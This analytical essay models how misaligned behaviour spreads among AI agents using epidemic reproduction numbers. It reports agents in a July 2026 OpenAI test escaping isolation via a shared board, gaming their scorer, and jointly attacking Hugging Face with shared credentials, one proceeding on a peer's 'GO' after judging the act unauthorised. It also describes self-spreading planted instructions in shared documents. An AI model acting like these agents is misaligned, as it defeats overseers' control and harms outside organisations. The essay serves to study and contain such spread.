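Even when researchers count how many agents a carrier converts, the count for the first carrier may be a poor estimate for later ones. In the test by Niu and colleagues, only the two agents with the weakest private sources were susceptible to the false answer, but the experimenters could give it to any of the six. If all six are connected, a first carrier that is one of the four resistant agents converts both susceptible agents, while one that is itself susceptible converts only the other. The average is (4 × 2 + 2 × 1)/6 = 1.667, which matches the observed value.

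After that, every new carrier is one of the two susceptible agents and can convert at most one other agent. The matrix for these two agents has a spectral radius of 1, not 1.667, because resistant agents never become carriers unless an experimenter makes them carriers. The figure of 1.667 therefore depends as much on which agent the experimenters chose to start with as on the network.

The chains that Papadopoulos and colleagues built show a similar gap with more natural interactions. In each session, a carrier met one clean agent, and the two could exchange messages for ten turns each. Between sessions, every agent lost its context and kept only its files. Newly converted agents then met more clean ones, for up to ten hops. Each hop had a fixed number of meetings, so the chains measure the chance of transmission per meeting but not how many meetings carriers would have.

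| Carrier | Share of later carriers | Converted the other agent | Failed because of the carrier | Failed because of the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, prepared by the researchers | – | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later, behaviour stored in the file loaded at every start | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later, behaviour stored in another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

The drop from 61% to 55% and 17% happened because later carriers often failed to pass the behaviour on at all, for example by never mentioning it. Recipients did not become more resistant. Excluding failures due to the carrier, the first carriers converted about 62% of the agents they met, and later carriers of the main kind converted about 71%. A benchmark that gives an agent a behaviour and observes what that agent does cannot detect these failures to pass it on.

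If the two kinds of later carrier keep occurring in the same proportions, the average chance of transmission after the first hop is 0.88 × 55% + 0.12 × 17%, or about 50%. If a carrier has 1.8 meetings on average, R0 is then 0.91, which is below the threshold of 1. Using the first-hop rate alone would give an R0 of about 1.10 and wrongly place the system above the threshold.

The average also doesn't show how well behaviours survived repeated transmission. Infection rates for the best-spreading behaviours stayed fairly steady over many hops, but some ideas changed so much that agents ended up passing on something else. An analyst has to decide beforehand whether a changed version still counts as the same behaviour.

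Zhang and colleagues also ran chains of up to five hops. When one hop succeeded, the next succeeded 74% to 96% of the time, depending on the route of transmission. High rates over several hops are evidence that a behaviour survives being passed on, but not that the number of carriers would grow, because each carrier in a chain has only one agent to convert.

### Reconstructing an outbreak

An analyst who knows which agent converted which can count how many others each agent converted, without assuming the number of contacts. *Share-Borne AI Virus* provides such a record for assistants that belong to different people and never message each other, but read documents that other people's assistants wrote. The researchers planted an instruction in a document, and an assistant became a carrier when it stored the instruction's goal in its memory or wrote it into a new document.

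The largest simulations had 30 assistants, three planted documents and up to 60 time steps. The researchers ran four models on three different sets of tasks, which makes 12 runs. They attributed each new carrier to the author of the last contaminated document it had read. Most cases left little doubt, since 90% of the carriers outside the starting group had read no document known to be contaminated before the one that converted them. The table shows the average number of offspring, R, for assistants that became carriers early and for those that did so later:

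| Model | Early carriers | R, steps 0–15 | R, steps 16–30 | Share of assistants reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19 | 1.32 | 0.94 | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25 | 2.12 | 0.41 | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30 | 1.57 | 0.57 | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29 | 1.59 | 0.68 | 90–100% |

These are the closest published figures to a measured R0 for AI agents. Unlike the tests of single handovers, they include contacts, adoption and how long carriers stay active. But a script fixed who would read and write what, so the figures apply only to the simulated workplace. The researchers also used outside help to keep copies of the instruction accurate, so the figures are weaker evidence of how well assistants would spread it unaided.

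The early figures probably underestimate R0 for these simulations. By step 15, between a fifth and a third of the assistants were already carriers, and R includes everything an early carrier did until the end of the run. Early carriers therefore spent much of their time among assistants that others had already converted. In a larger population, they would have had more assistants left to convert.

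The smaller simulations, with 3 to 12 assistants, measured contact and adoption separately. When a clean assistant read a contaminated document, it adopted the planted goal 69% of the time with GPT-5.6 Luna and every time with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But only 18 to 55% of the documents that clean assistants read were contaminated, depending on the model. Carriers often wrote documents without the goal, so many contacts passed nothing on, even with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its early R in the large simulations was only about 20% higher than Luna's.

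The paper also fits the probability that a chain of transmission gets one hop longer, which ranges from 0.71 for Luna to 0.98 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This probability concerns only the longest chain in a run and ignores the branches, so it stays below one even in a growing outbreak. A reader could also mistake it for a reproduction number.

### How long to follow a carrier

The generation intervals in the large simulations had a median of 10 time steps, and half of them lay between 7 and 16. An assistant converted at step 45 of a 55-step run therefore had time to produce only about half the offspring it would have produced in a longer run. For this reason, *Share-Borne AI Virus* gives no R for assistants converted after step 30.

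Documents can make the interval much longer. In one run with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a single document that an assistant wrote at step 5 converted 14 other assistants over the next 41 steps. An analyst who stopped counting when that assistant's memory was next cleared would miss many of these conversions.

The generation interval is also necessary for estimating R0 from a curve of cases when nobody knows who converted whom. If all intervals have the same length T and the number of new carriers grows at the rate r, then

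R0 = e^(rT)

If new carriers double every 14 steps and the interval is 10 steps, R0 is about 1.64. If the interval is 5 steps, the same doubling time gives an R0 of about 1.28. The method needs a phase of exponential growth, which small populations may not have. In the simulations with 30 assistants, the number of carriers rose roughly linearly, by about one every two steps.

### Why a finished outbreak gives the wrong average

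Suppose one carrier starts an outbreak that eventually reaches N agents, counting the first. Every carrier except the first has exactly one parent, so there are N − 1 conversions in all. The average number of offspring is

(N − 1)/N

In a finished outbreak that began with one agent, the average number of agents to which each affected agent passed the behaviour is 0.95 if the outbreak reached 20 agents and 0.999 if it reached 1,000. This average depends only on the number of agents reached, so it is below one whether R0 was 1.2 or 12. Someone who averaged over the full record of a large outbreak would conclude that the behaviour had been just below the threshold.

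The 12 large simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus* produced 318 carriers, of which 286 had not started with a planted document. The average number of offspring per carrier is therefore at most about 286/318 = 0.90, although the early carriers averaged 1.66. The early carriers averaged more than one because the outbreak was growing, and the later ones averaged less than one because few clean assistants were left.

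Estimates of R0 from early generations can also be too high if an analyst looks only at outbreaks that became large. In the earlier example with ten contacts and an adoption probability of 0.12, R0 is 1.2 and about a third of introductions take off. The first carrier in those introductions has 1.9 offspring on average, because an introduction is more likely to take off when its first carrier has more offspring. Investigators usually notice an incident because it grew, so an unbiased estimate has to include the introductions that ended after one or two agents. These leave few traces unless someone looks for them.

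### A few carriers cause most cases

In the same 12 simulations, 53% of carriers converted nobody, and the most active 20% caused 69% of conversions. Epidemiologists call this superspreading and describe it with a dispersion parameter, k. If carriers convert m others on average, the variance in the usual model is m + m²/k. A small k means a few carriers convert many others and most convert none. Estimates of k for SARS and COVID-19 lie roughly between 0.1 and 0.6. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports 0.37 for Kimi-K2.6, 0.62 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 1.18 for GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-5.6 Luna showed no superspreading, and none of its carriers converted more than three others.

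Like the variable lifetimes in the earlier example, a small k leaves R0 unchanged but makes extinction more likely. With the pooled values from the simulations, an R of 1.66 and a k of 0.79, a line that starts with a single carrier dies out 64% of the time. It would die out 33% of the time if all carriers had the same expected number of offspring.

Superspreading also makes R0 harder to estimate. With Kimi-K2.6, a single assistant made 19 of the 53 conversions by early carriers. Without that assistant, R would be 1.42 instead of 2.12. The variance formula gives a rough 95% interval of 0.6 to 3.6 for that model, and the intervals for the other three models also include 1. Only the pooled estimate has an interval entirely above 1, at 1.2 to 2.1, and that interval is too narrow because assistants in the same run are not independent.

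The three carriers with the most offspring, 19, 16 and 12, were each the most widely read assistant in their run. Readership hardly changed the chance of adoption. Among assistants with at least five turns, 93% of those with many readers and 92% of those with few became carriers. Readership therefore mainly affects the columns of K, which count the offspring of each type of carrier. Dividing agents into types by how many others read them can capture much of the variation in offspring in the matrix and help identify the agents whose output most needs checking.

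### Selected behaviours and agent social networks

In most of these experiments, the researchers looked for something that would spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues tried many versions of each idea and kept the ones that spread best. For *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the researchers used 4,002 trial runs to find an instruction that worked on GPT-5.6 Luna. The instruction reached a second assistant in 13% of those runs, but the version they chose did so in 57% of the test runs.

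These results show what a determined attacker might achieve. They overstate how far an ordinary mistake or bad habit would spread, because nobody has selected it for its ability to spread. How much they overstate this is unknown, because no comparable experiment has followed a behaviour that started with the agents themselves.

Records from social networks for AI agents could help estimate the matrix, since agents there interact without an experimenter arranging it. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month on one such network, Moltbook. Hostile posts early in a discussion led to more conflict in later replies. But the agents rarely escalated disputes with one another and tended to disengage instead.

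This is evidence that agents influence each other within one discussion. To estimate an entry of K from it, a researcher would have to check whether an agent that picked up hostility in one discussion then made other agents hostile elsewhere. They would also need a control group of agents that read similar discussions without the hostile posts, because a contentious subject can make many agents hostile on its own.

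Papadopoulos and colleagues searched Moltbook for ideas that carry instructions to pass them on. They found several attempts but no evidence that any had spread very successfully. They also built a local imitation of the site, where even their selection method failed to produce an idea that spread well through posts alone. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the idea. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 Moltbook posts within 72 hours that contained hidden or open instructions aimed at AI readers, but this count includes attempts whether or not they succeeded.

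Both findings suggest that R0 is lower on such a site than in a chain of private conversations, at least for the ideas tested so far. However, a few failed attempts are not enough to show that it is below one.

### An experiment for a two-type matrix

Wu and colleagues propose experiments on whole populations of agents that record what each session read and what it then did. Niu and colleagues recommend measuring transmission between pairs of agents using claims that arise naturally. An experiment that combines these ideas could replace the made-up entries in the earlier matrix for coordinators and workers with measured ones.

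The researchers first choose a behaviour that they can recognise in the logs, preferably one that an agent has produced on its own, and define in advance what counts as adopting it. Then they let a carrier convert some coordinators and workers, and save the converted agents with their contexts and files. They use these saved agents as the starting carriers for the main experiment, so that it does not start with a carrier they prepared by hand.

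In each run, one saved carrier joins an otherwise clean copy of the system. The agents work on realistic tasks, and the researchers count how many coordinators and how many workers the carrier converts. As soon as an agent converts, the researchers stop other agents from reading its output, so that all conversions come from the starting carrier and new carriers don't compete with it. A run continues until the carrier and everything it wrote have stopped converting agents, or for several generation intervals.

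Matching runs without a carrier show how often agents start the behaviour on their own. If workers do so an average of 0.1 times per run, the researchers subtract 0.1 from the average number of workers converted in runs with a carrier.

The average for runs that start with a coordinator fills the first column of K, and the average for runs that start with a worker fills the second. Suppose there are 200 runs of each kind, the averages equal the earlier invented values, and offspring vary as much as in the pooled document simulations, with k = 0.79. The matrix with approximate 95% confidence intervals would then be:

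| New carriers caused | by one coordinator | by one worker |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinators | 0.6 (0.46–0.74) | 0.2 (0.13–0.27) |
| Workers | 1.5 (1.21–1.79) | 0.7 (0.54–0.86) |

The spectral radius is 1.2, with uncertainty from the errors in all four entries. The simplest way to find its interval is to resample the runs. A program draws 200 coordinator runs and 200 worker runs at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and calculates the matrix and its spectral radius. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. In this example, the interval would be about 1.02 to 1.38, just enough to conclude that the system is above the threshold.

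With 100 runs of each kind, the interval would be 0.95 to 1.45, which includes the threshold of 1 and so would not show whether the behaviour can keep spreading. If all carriers of a type had the same expected number of offspring, the same number of runs would give 1.03 to 1.37. Superspreading therefore roughly doubles the number of runs needed.

The runs also need to cover many sets of tasks. In the smaller simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the share of assistants reached with GPT-5.6 Luna or Kimi-K2.6 ranged from none to all, even between sets of tasks with a similar workload. If several runs use the same tasks, the program should resample whole sets, because repeating one set 200 times gives little information about the others.

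An entry that appears to be zero may still be large enough to matter. In the earlier example of planners and workers, the system reached its threshold if each worker converted an average of only 0.025 planners. A researcher who saw no worker carrier convert a planner would need to have followed about 120 of them to rule out that average with 95% confidence. Following 20 would rule out only averages above 0.15, which is six times the threshold value, so it would not show that the system is safe.

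## The July 2026 message board incident at OpenAI

The best-documented spread of misaligned behaviour among AI agents outside a planned experiment happened at OpenAI in July 2026. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), this is the first publicly documented cyberattack that AI systems carried out autonomously against an organisation outside the experiment.

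*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the messages. The three investigators, from Redwood Research and the AI evaluator METR, worked at OpenAI for six days.

### From a request for help to an attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string (the flag). From July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them in separate sandboxes. Most of those involved in the incident ran on an internal research model trained to be persistent, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Some tasks were impossible because the specified flaw gave no way to reach the flag. All the agents could install software from one shared server, and some that were stuck noticed traces of other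 agents there.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 7, 21:00 | The first runs in the investigators' data begin |
| July 8, by 17:00 | Some agents exchange messages on a first, smaller board |
| July 8, 23:00 | An agent with an impossible task starts the main board by asking for help |
| July 9, 02:00 | 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages |
| July 9, 05:00 | 76 agents have posted 1,953 messages |
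| July 10 | An agent posts working Hugging Face credentials, and OpenAI launches more agents |
| July 11, 04:40 | The same agent finds a way to read data from Hugging Face's servers |
| July 11, from 06:00 | The share of agents on the board that take part in the attack climbs steeply |
| July 12, 01:30 | Many agents stop running at the same moment |
| July 13 | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |

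By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had used the main board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. When the attack began, 533 agents had been using the board for at least four hours. Over 90% of those 533 took part, though some may have done so only briefly.

Within hours of meeting on the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, so they did not need Hugging Face to find their flags. But they wrongly believed that OpenAI's scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the specified flaw. They hoped to find information about the scorer at Hugging Face.

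Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
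| An assignment from another agent or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. The classifying agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

### The board as a reservoir

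An agent could influence others without contacting them directly, by leaving a post that any agent could read if it found the board later. Diseases such as cholera spread in a similar way, when infected people contaminate water that others drink. Epidemiologists treat the water as a separate type in the model, called a reservoir.

For the board, one type is agents that take part and the other is posts. Let w be the average number of posts that an agent writes, and r the average number of agents that start taking part because of one post. With agents in the first row and column, the matrix is

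K = [[0, r], [w, 0]]

The diagonal is zero because agents recruit others only through posts, and posts do not produce further posts by themselves. The eigenvalues satisfy λ² − rw = 0, so

ρ(K) = √(rw)

Participation can sustain itself when rw is above one. If each agent writes 50 posts and one post in 40 brings in a new agent, rw is 1.25 and ρ(K) is about 1.12. The number of agents then grows by a factor of 1.25 every two generations, one for writing and one for reading, as in the earlier example of a mosquito-borne disease. An analyst who does not count posts as carriers would report 1.25 as R0.

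A post that stays readable after the agent that wrote it stops running can keep bringing in other agents, which raises r. Suppose an agent runs for 10 hours and writes 5 posts an hour, so w is 50, and each readable post brings in 0.0015 agents an hour. If posts disappear after 10 hours, r is 0.015 and rw is 0.75, so participation fades. If posts stay readable for five days, r is 0.18 and rw is 9, so participation grows even though the agents behave as before.

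Lasting posts can also preserve a behaviour through a period when no agents carrying it are active. After July 13, a later set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted a message-signing method that the first set had developed. According to OpenAI's technical report, on July 19 agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain administrator access.

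OpenAI had already emptied the reservoir once, when it rebuilt the server in early July and the notes that agents in training had been leaving each other since May disappeared. Some agents were exchanging messages again within about 20 hours of the first new runs. Deleting posts removes the current carriers of that type, but it does not change w or r for future posts or stop agents from starting a new board.

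The matrix probably overstates growth once the board is full. An agent that finds one post usually finds the others too, so the two-thousandth post adds little to the chance that an agent joins. In the first three hours, 52 agents followed the founder onto the board. In the next three hours only 23 more did, although there were many more posts to find. There may also have been fewer stuck agents left to join. Either way, r falls as the board fills, so K should use only its value near the start.

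Agents also differed greatly in how much they wrote. One coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. With two types of agent, the spectral radius becomes

ρ(K) = √(r₁w₁ + r₂w₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the numbers of agents of each type that one post brings in. To use invented numbers, suppose ordinary agents write 40 posts each and a post brings in 0.02 of them, which contributes 0.8. If coordinators write 400 posts each and a post brings in only 0.001 of them, they contribute another 0.4. The total is 1.2, so a few coordinators are enough to take the system over the threshold.

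### Contagion or a shared cause

The reservoir model assumes that posts caused agents to join. But many agents had the same problem, an impossible task, and might have looked for the same way out on their own.

Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas analysed this difficulty for human networks in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (2011). Suppose people with a certain trait tend to become friends and also tend to take up a certain behaviour. One person's behaviour then predicts a friend's later behaviour, even if neither influences the other. Researchers generally cannot distinguish this from contagion using observational data unless they measure the trait or make strong assumptions about it. Knowing who acted first does not solve the problem, because the trait may take effect sooner in one person than the other.

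The same thing can happen with agents. Suppose 200 of 1,000 agents have impossible tasks. Half of these find a board, compared with 5% of the other 800. Now suppose the board has no influence at all, and 90% of agents with impossible tasks cheat, compared with 10% of the rest:

| | Agents | Cheat | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the board | 140 | 94 | 67% |
| Not on the board | 860 | 166 | 19% |

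Agents on the board cheat more than three times as often as other agents, but only because more of them have impossible tasks. Comparing agents with the same kind of task would remove the difference. OpenAI could make such comparisons because it knows each agent's task, model and budget. But this would not account for causes that nobody recorded, such as an agent's chance decision early in a run to inspect the shared server.

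There is strong evidence that shared causes brought agents to the board. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Each of these tasks was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700. Agents were also more likely to take part when OpenAI let them reason for longer. The research model had trained during the period of the earlier message board, and serious unauthorised communication had become more common over one of the training runs that produced it.

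Agents also started boards independently. The agent that founded the main board did not know that other agents had started one hours earlier. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a single configuration line listing a shared message board was enough for agents to start coordinating on it. Interest in Hugging Face could also arise independently, as in May, when an agent in a training run used an exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file.

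The evidence for contagion is stronger for the attack itself. The agents' tasks did not change on July 11, but the share of agents on the board that took part rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent's discovery. New batches of agents launched on July 10 and 11 help explain why the board grew, since they gave each post more potential readers, but they cannot explain why over 90% of the 533 agents joined, because those agents were already on the board before the attack began.

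The transcripts also show agents directly influencing one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that stopped because it considered an action unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Other agents reused credentials and methods they had found on the board.

The stated reasons are harder to interpret. Only 21 of the 100 agents mentioned helping others, while 97 wanted to learn about the scorer, which looks like a motive each agent had independently. But the false belief that the scorer read transcripts also circulated on the board, so some agents may have picked up the motive there. One agent wrote "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue," which cites both an individual reason and the influence of peers.

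A smaller example from the same board shows how independent invention and copying can mix. On July 9 an agent created a mailbox, a place where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later a second agent had the same idea, apparently independently. The next day, a further agent inspected another agent's new mailbox and explicitly copied it within about seven minutes. Counting mailboxes would not distinguish the independent inventions from the copy.

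Most plausibly, impossible tasks and training brought agents to the board, and posts then spread the attack among them. The agent that made the July 11 discovery had earlier joined a search for credentials that began with another agent's request on the board, so the discovery was not simply an outside event like a faulty software release. Because more participants made such discoveries more likely, the effects of these discoveries belong in K.

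### What the logs could show

The published totals can't be used to estimate rw. Dividing 70,000 messages and files by 1,200 agents gives a w of about 58, and dividing the 1,199 agents after the founder by 70,000 gives an r of about 0.017. Their product is 0.999, but the same calculation would give a value just below one for any outbreak that started with one agent, because of the finished-outbreak bias described earlier.

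The early growth is no more conclusive. The number of agents grew from 1 to 53 in three hours, doubling about every 31 minutes. If agents typically joined 10 minutes after the agent that recruited them, the formula for growth rates gives an rw of about 1.25. If they joined an hour after, it gives about 3.8. Wijk and colleagues do not report these generation intervals. Growth also slowed sharply after three hours, and the calculation assumes that every new agent joined because of an earlier one.

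The logs are detailed enough for a better estimate. The investigators traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that wrote them. They also reconstructed when each agent first read the board, posted and joined the attack. Where they could check these times against known ones, the median error was 12 seconds. An analyst could use these records to estimate generation intervals and to count how many agents read each post before joining. It would be hard to tell which post led an agent to join, since the agent might have read dozens.

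For the same reason, the 90% figure is not the probability that an agent joins after one exposure. If each agent saw 50 relevant posts, and each post independently had a 4.5% chance of getting it to join, about 90% of agents would join. The posts' effects may not have been independent, because an agent may be influenced by how many others it sees taking part.

The largest gap concerns agents that did not join the attack. About 500 agents used the board without joining, but this group includes both agents whose runs ended before July 11 and agents that saw the attack and declined. OpenAI quotes some that declined, including one that wrote "clearly unethical. We won't", but does not say how many did. The investigators also selected their main set of transcripts by searching for use of the board, so they had no comparison group of agents that never found it. Without that group, they could not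 estimate how many agents would have attacked Hugging Face on their own.

The two models may also have differed in how readily their agents joined the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in that set, about 10%, but only about 5% of the agents in the attack. If there were 700 attackers, about 29% of the Sol agents joined, compared with 62% of the agents running on the research model. The gap could reflect different adoption probabilities, or Sol agents may have had less time on the board.

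Researchers could learn more from an experiment than from the logs. They could start copies of the same agents on the same tasks, show the board to half of them and hide it from the rest. This is much easier with agents than with people, but OpenAI has closed off access to the research model behind the incident. A test with GPT-5.6 Sol would measure K for a different population of agents.

### Why activity fell

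Activity on the board dropped after about 01:30 on July 12, when many agents stopped at once. The attack's eleven most important coordinators had all stopped by early that morning. Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably ended the runs, because agents from two batches with different start times stopped together. The attack had also produced little that helped the agents trick the scorer, which may have reduced the remaining agents' interest.

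The fall is therefore not evidence that agents had corrected themselves or that rw had dropped below one before the shutdown. Ending a run stops a carrier from writing more posts, but its existing posts stay readable. The shutdown also cuts short any count of offspring. An agent that joined the attack at 08:30 on July 11 and stopped with the others had only 17 hours to write posts, though those posts could still bring in recruits afterwards. The investigators' copy of the board runs to July 19, but their main set of transcripts covers only July 7 to 13 and would not show what later recruits had read.

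## When adoption depends on several peers at once

Nearly all the established agents on OpenAI's message board joined the attack, perhaps partly because they saw how many others were taking part. The next-generation matrix cannot represent this effect because it gives each exposure a fixed and independent probability of causing adoption.

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) model the spread of false claims among agents. They explicitly assume that, in every round, each neighbour holding the claim makes one independent attempt to pass it on, which succeeds with probability β. An agent with k such neighbours adopts the claim with probability 1 − (1 − β)^k. When β is small, this is about kβ, so two such neighbours are roughly twice as persuasive as one. If two are much more than twice as persuasive, a matrix built from the effect of one neighbour can give the wrong forecast.

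### Behaviours that need two carriers

The sociologists Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, call a behaviour a complex contagion if people adopt it only after contact with two or more sources, not just repeated contact with one. A simple contagion, such as a cold, can be caught from one infected person, although it may take several meetings. Centola and Macy suggest that people wait for a second source when a behaviour is risky, hard to believe or of doubtful legitimacy. An AI agent might likewise treat a forbidden shortcut as acceptable only after seeing two other agents take it.

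Suppose 101 agents form a ring in which each can read the two nearest agents on either side. An agent adopts the behaviour once two of its four neighbours are carriers, and carriers never stop. If only one agent starts as a carrier, no other agent has more than one carrier among its neighbours, so nobody adopts. Every entry of K is therefore zero, and so is its spectral radius.

Two adjacent seeds spread the behaviour to the whole ring. The agent just beyond each end of the pair can read both seeds, so it adopts. The next agent can then read two carriers as well, and the behaviour advances by one agent in each direction per step until it has reached everyone after 50 steps. Seeds up to four places apart also convert the whole ring. If they are further apart, no agent can read both, so the behaviour doesn't spread. Two seeds placed at random therefore have an 8% chance of converting all the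 other agents, and otherwise convert none.

A small exception to the rule of two makes the forecast from K worse. Suppose an agent with one carrier neighbour decides once and adopts with probability 0.05, while an agent with two always adopts. One seed now converts 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 agents on average, so ρ(K) is 0.2, and the formula for subcritical spread gives an expected total of 1.25 cases. But if any of the four neighbours adopts, two carriers are close together and the whole ring follows. The chance of this is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, so the true expected total is about 20 cases.

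K fails here because it assumes that carriers are rare among the agents each carrier can reach. In a large, well-mixed population, two early carriers rarely reach the same agent. On the ring, a carrier and the agent it has just converted share neighbours, so carriers are common locally even when they are rare overall. The same is true in teams where all the agents read one another.

Complex contagion also changes which networks are dangerous. Replacing a local link on the ring with a shortcut to a distant agent speeds up a simple contagion. Under the strict rule of two, the shortcut does not help because the distant agent still has only one carrier neighbour, and the loss of the local link can stop the behaviour from passing that point. Centola and Macy calculate that a behaviour with a threshold of two needs three suitably placed links to form a shortcut. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based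 contagions*, a 2018 reply, finds that long links regain their advantage if individuals sometimes adopt below their threshold. On the ring, one such early adoption can supply the missing second carrier.

The effect of extra links also depends on whether non-carriers count against adoption. If an agent adopts when half of its sources are carriers, it needs two carriers if it has four sources and ten if it has twenty, so adding links to non-carriers can stop a spread. But in K, adding a link without reducing traffic on the others can never lower R0.

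### Widespread adoption below the threshold

Adoption can also rise smoothly with prevalence, x, the share of agents that are carriers. Suppose a carrier's chance of converting a susceptible agent is proportional to 1 + αx, where α measures how much other carriers reinforce its influence. Agents mix evenly and become susceptible again when they recover. With time in average carrier lifetimes,

x′ = R0(1 + αx)(1 − x)x − x

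When x is close to zero, the factors 1 + αx and 1 − x are both close to one, so α has no effect on K or R0. At higher prevalence it matters a great deal. A steady state with some carriers requires

R0(1 + αx)(1 − x) = 1

The left side is the number of new carriers that each carrier produces at prevalence x. Without reinforcement it can only fall as x rises, because fewer susceptible agents remain. With α = 3 it first rises, reaching a maximum at x = 1/3, where it equals R0 × 2 × 2/3, or 4R0/3. Carriers can therefore replace themselves at some prevalence whenever R0 is at least 0.75. Solving the equation for several values of R0 gives:

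| R0 | The behaviour dies out if prevalence starts below | Otherwise it settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | any value | – |
| 0.80 | 16.7% | 50.0% |
| 0.90 | 6.1% | 60.5% |
| 0.95 | 2.7% | 63.9% |
| 1.10 | never dies out | 70.9% |

Suppose each carrier contacts ten agents in its lifetime and a lone carrier converts 9% of them, so R0 is 0.9. When 60.5% of agents are carriers, only 3.9 of the ten contacts are with susceptible agents. But reinforcement has raised the chance of adoption to 25%, so each carrier produces one new carrier.

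*Backwards bifurcations and catastrophe in simple models of fatal diseases* (Dushoff, Huang and Castillo-Chavez, 1998) contrasts two ways an infection can respond to a slow rise in R0. In a forward bifurcation, prevalence is very low just above R0 = 1 and returns to zero if R0 drops below one again. In a backward bifurcation, prevalence jumps to a high level at R0 = 1, and lowering R0 to its former value may not remove the infection. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis. With α = 3, an operator who lowered R0 from 1.1 to 0.9 would see prevalence fall from 71% and level off at about 61%. The operator could end the outbreak by pushing R0 below 0.75 or, with R0 still at 0.9, by resetting enough agents at once to bring prevalence below 6.1%.

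Van den Driessche and Watmough (2000), in *A simple SIS epidemic model with a backward bifurcation*, proved that hysteresis can occur even in a simple epidemic model if the contact rate varies. In the equation above, when α is greater than one, the behaviour can persist only if R0 is at least 4α/(1 + α)². The lecture notes *Epidemic Models* work through the case α = 2, where this minimum is 8/9. With α = 10 it would be about 0.33.

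The 2002 paper by van den Driessche and Watmough gives a general test for backward bifurcation. K contains only the first-order effects of adding carriers near the carrier-free state, so the test uses the second-order effects at R0 = 1, which show whether the first few carriers make it easier or harder for the next ones to spread the behaviour. A positive result means the bifurcation is backward. Here the result is α − 1, because each additional percentage point of carriers raises the chance of adoption by α percent and removes about one percent of the susceptible agents.

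In one of their examples, a tuberculosis model, people who are infected but not yet infectious can progress faster if they are exposed again. Re-exposure doesn't change R0, but it makes the bifurcation backward if its effect is strong enough. The model of false claims by Niu and colleagues has a similar intermediate state, in which an AI agent has read a claim but not yet adopted or rejected it. If a second message from another carrier made adoption more likely, K in their model would stay the same, but the claim might persist below the threshold.

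Without reinforcement, prevalence rises gradually as spontaneous origination becomes more frequent, but with reinforcement a small increase in origination can cause a large rise. With R0 = 0.9 and α = 3, an origination rate of 0.001 per susceptible agent per carrier lifetime keeps prevalence at about 1.3%. At a rate of 0.002, the low steady state no longer exists, and prevalence eventually climbs to about 61% without any large introduction.

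### Language models that follow the majority

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found two stable outcomes in groups of language models. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, from political questions to cats versus dogs. In the main simulations, 50 copies of one model each held one opinion from a pair. At every step, a randomly chosen agent saw all the others' opinions and chose again, with no memory of its earlier choice.

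Let m be the share of agents that hold the first opinion minus the share that hold the second. The probability that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(c(m + h))]

Here c is the strength of conformity (β in the paper) and h is the model's own bias towards the first opinion. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so P rises in an S-shape as the majority grows. In a steady state, m = tanh(c(m + h)). If c is above one and the bias is small enough, this equation has two stable solutions, one on each side of zero.

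For example, when c is 2 and h is 0.2, an agent that sees an even split chooses the favoured opinion 69% of the time, but only 4% of the time if everyone else holds the other opinion. A group that starts evenly split ends with 99% of agents holding the favoured opinion. If more than about 72% start with the other opinion, the group settles with 94% holding it, even though each agent would be more likely to choose the favoured one if the group were evenly split.

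Each of these settled groups has a reproduction number. An agent keeps its opinion for one update on average, so an extra supporter of either opinion leads to c(1 − m²) further supporters. In the example, this number is 0.07 when most agents hold the favoured opinion and 0.48 when most hold the other. Both are below one, so a rare dissenter fails to win over either group. The unfavoured majority can last until a change in conformity or bias raises its number to one. De Marzo and colleagues derive the same condition from the physics of magnets.

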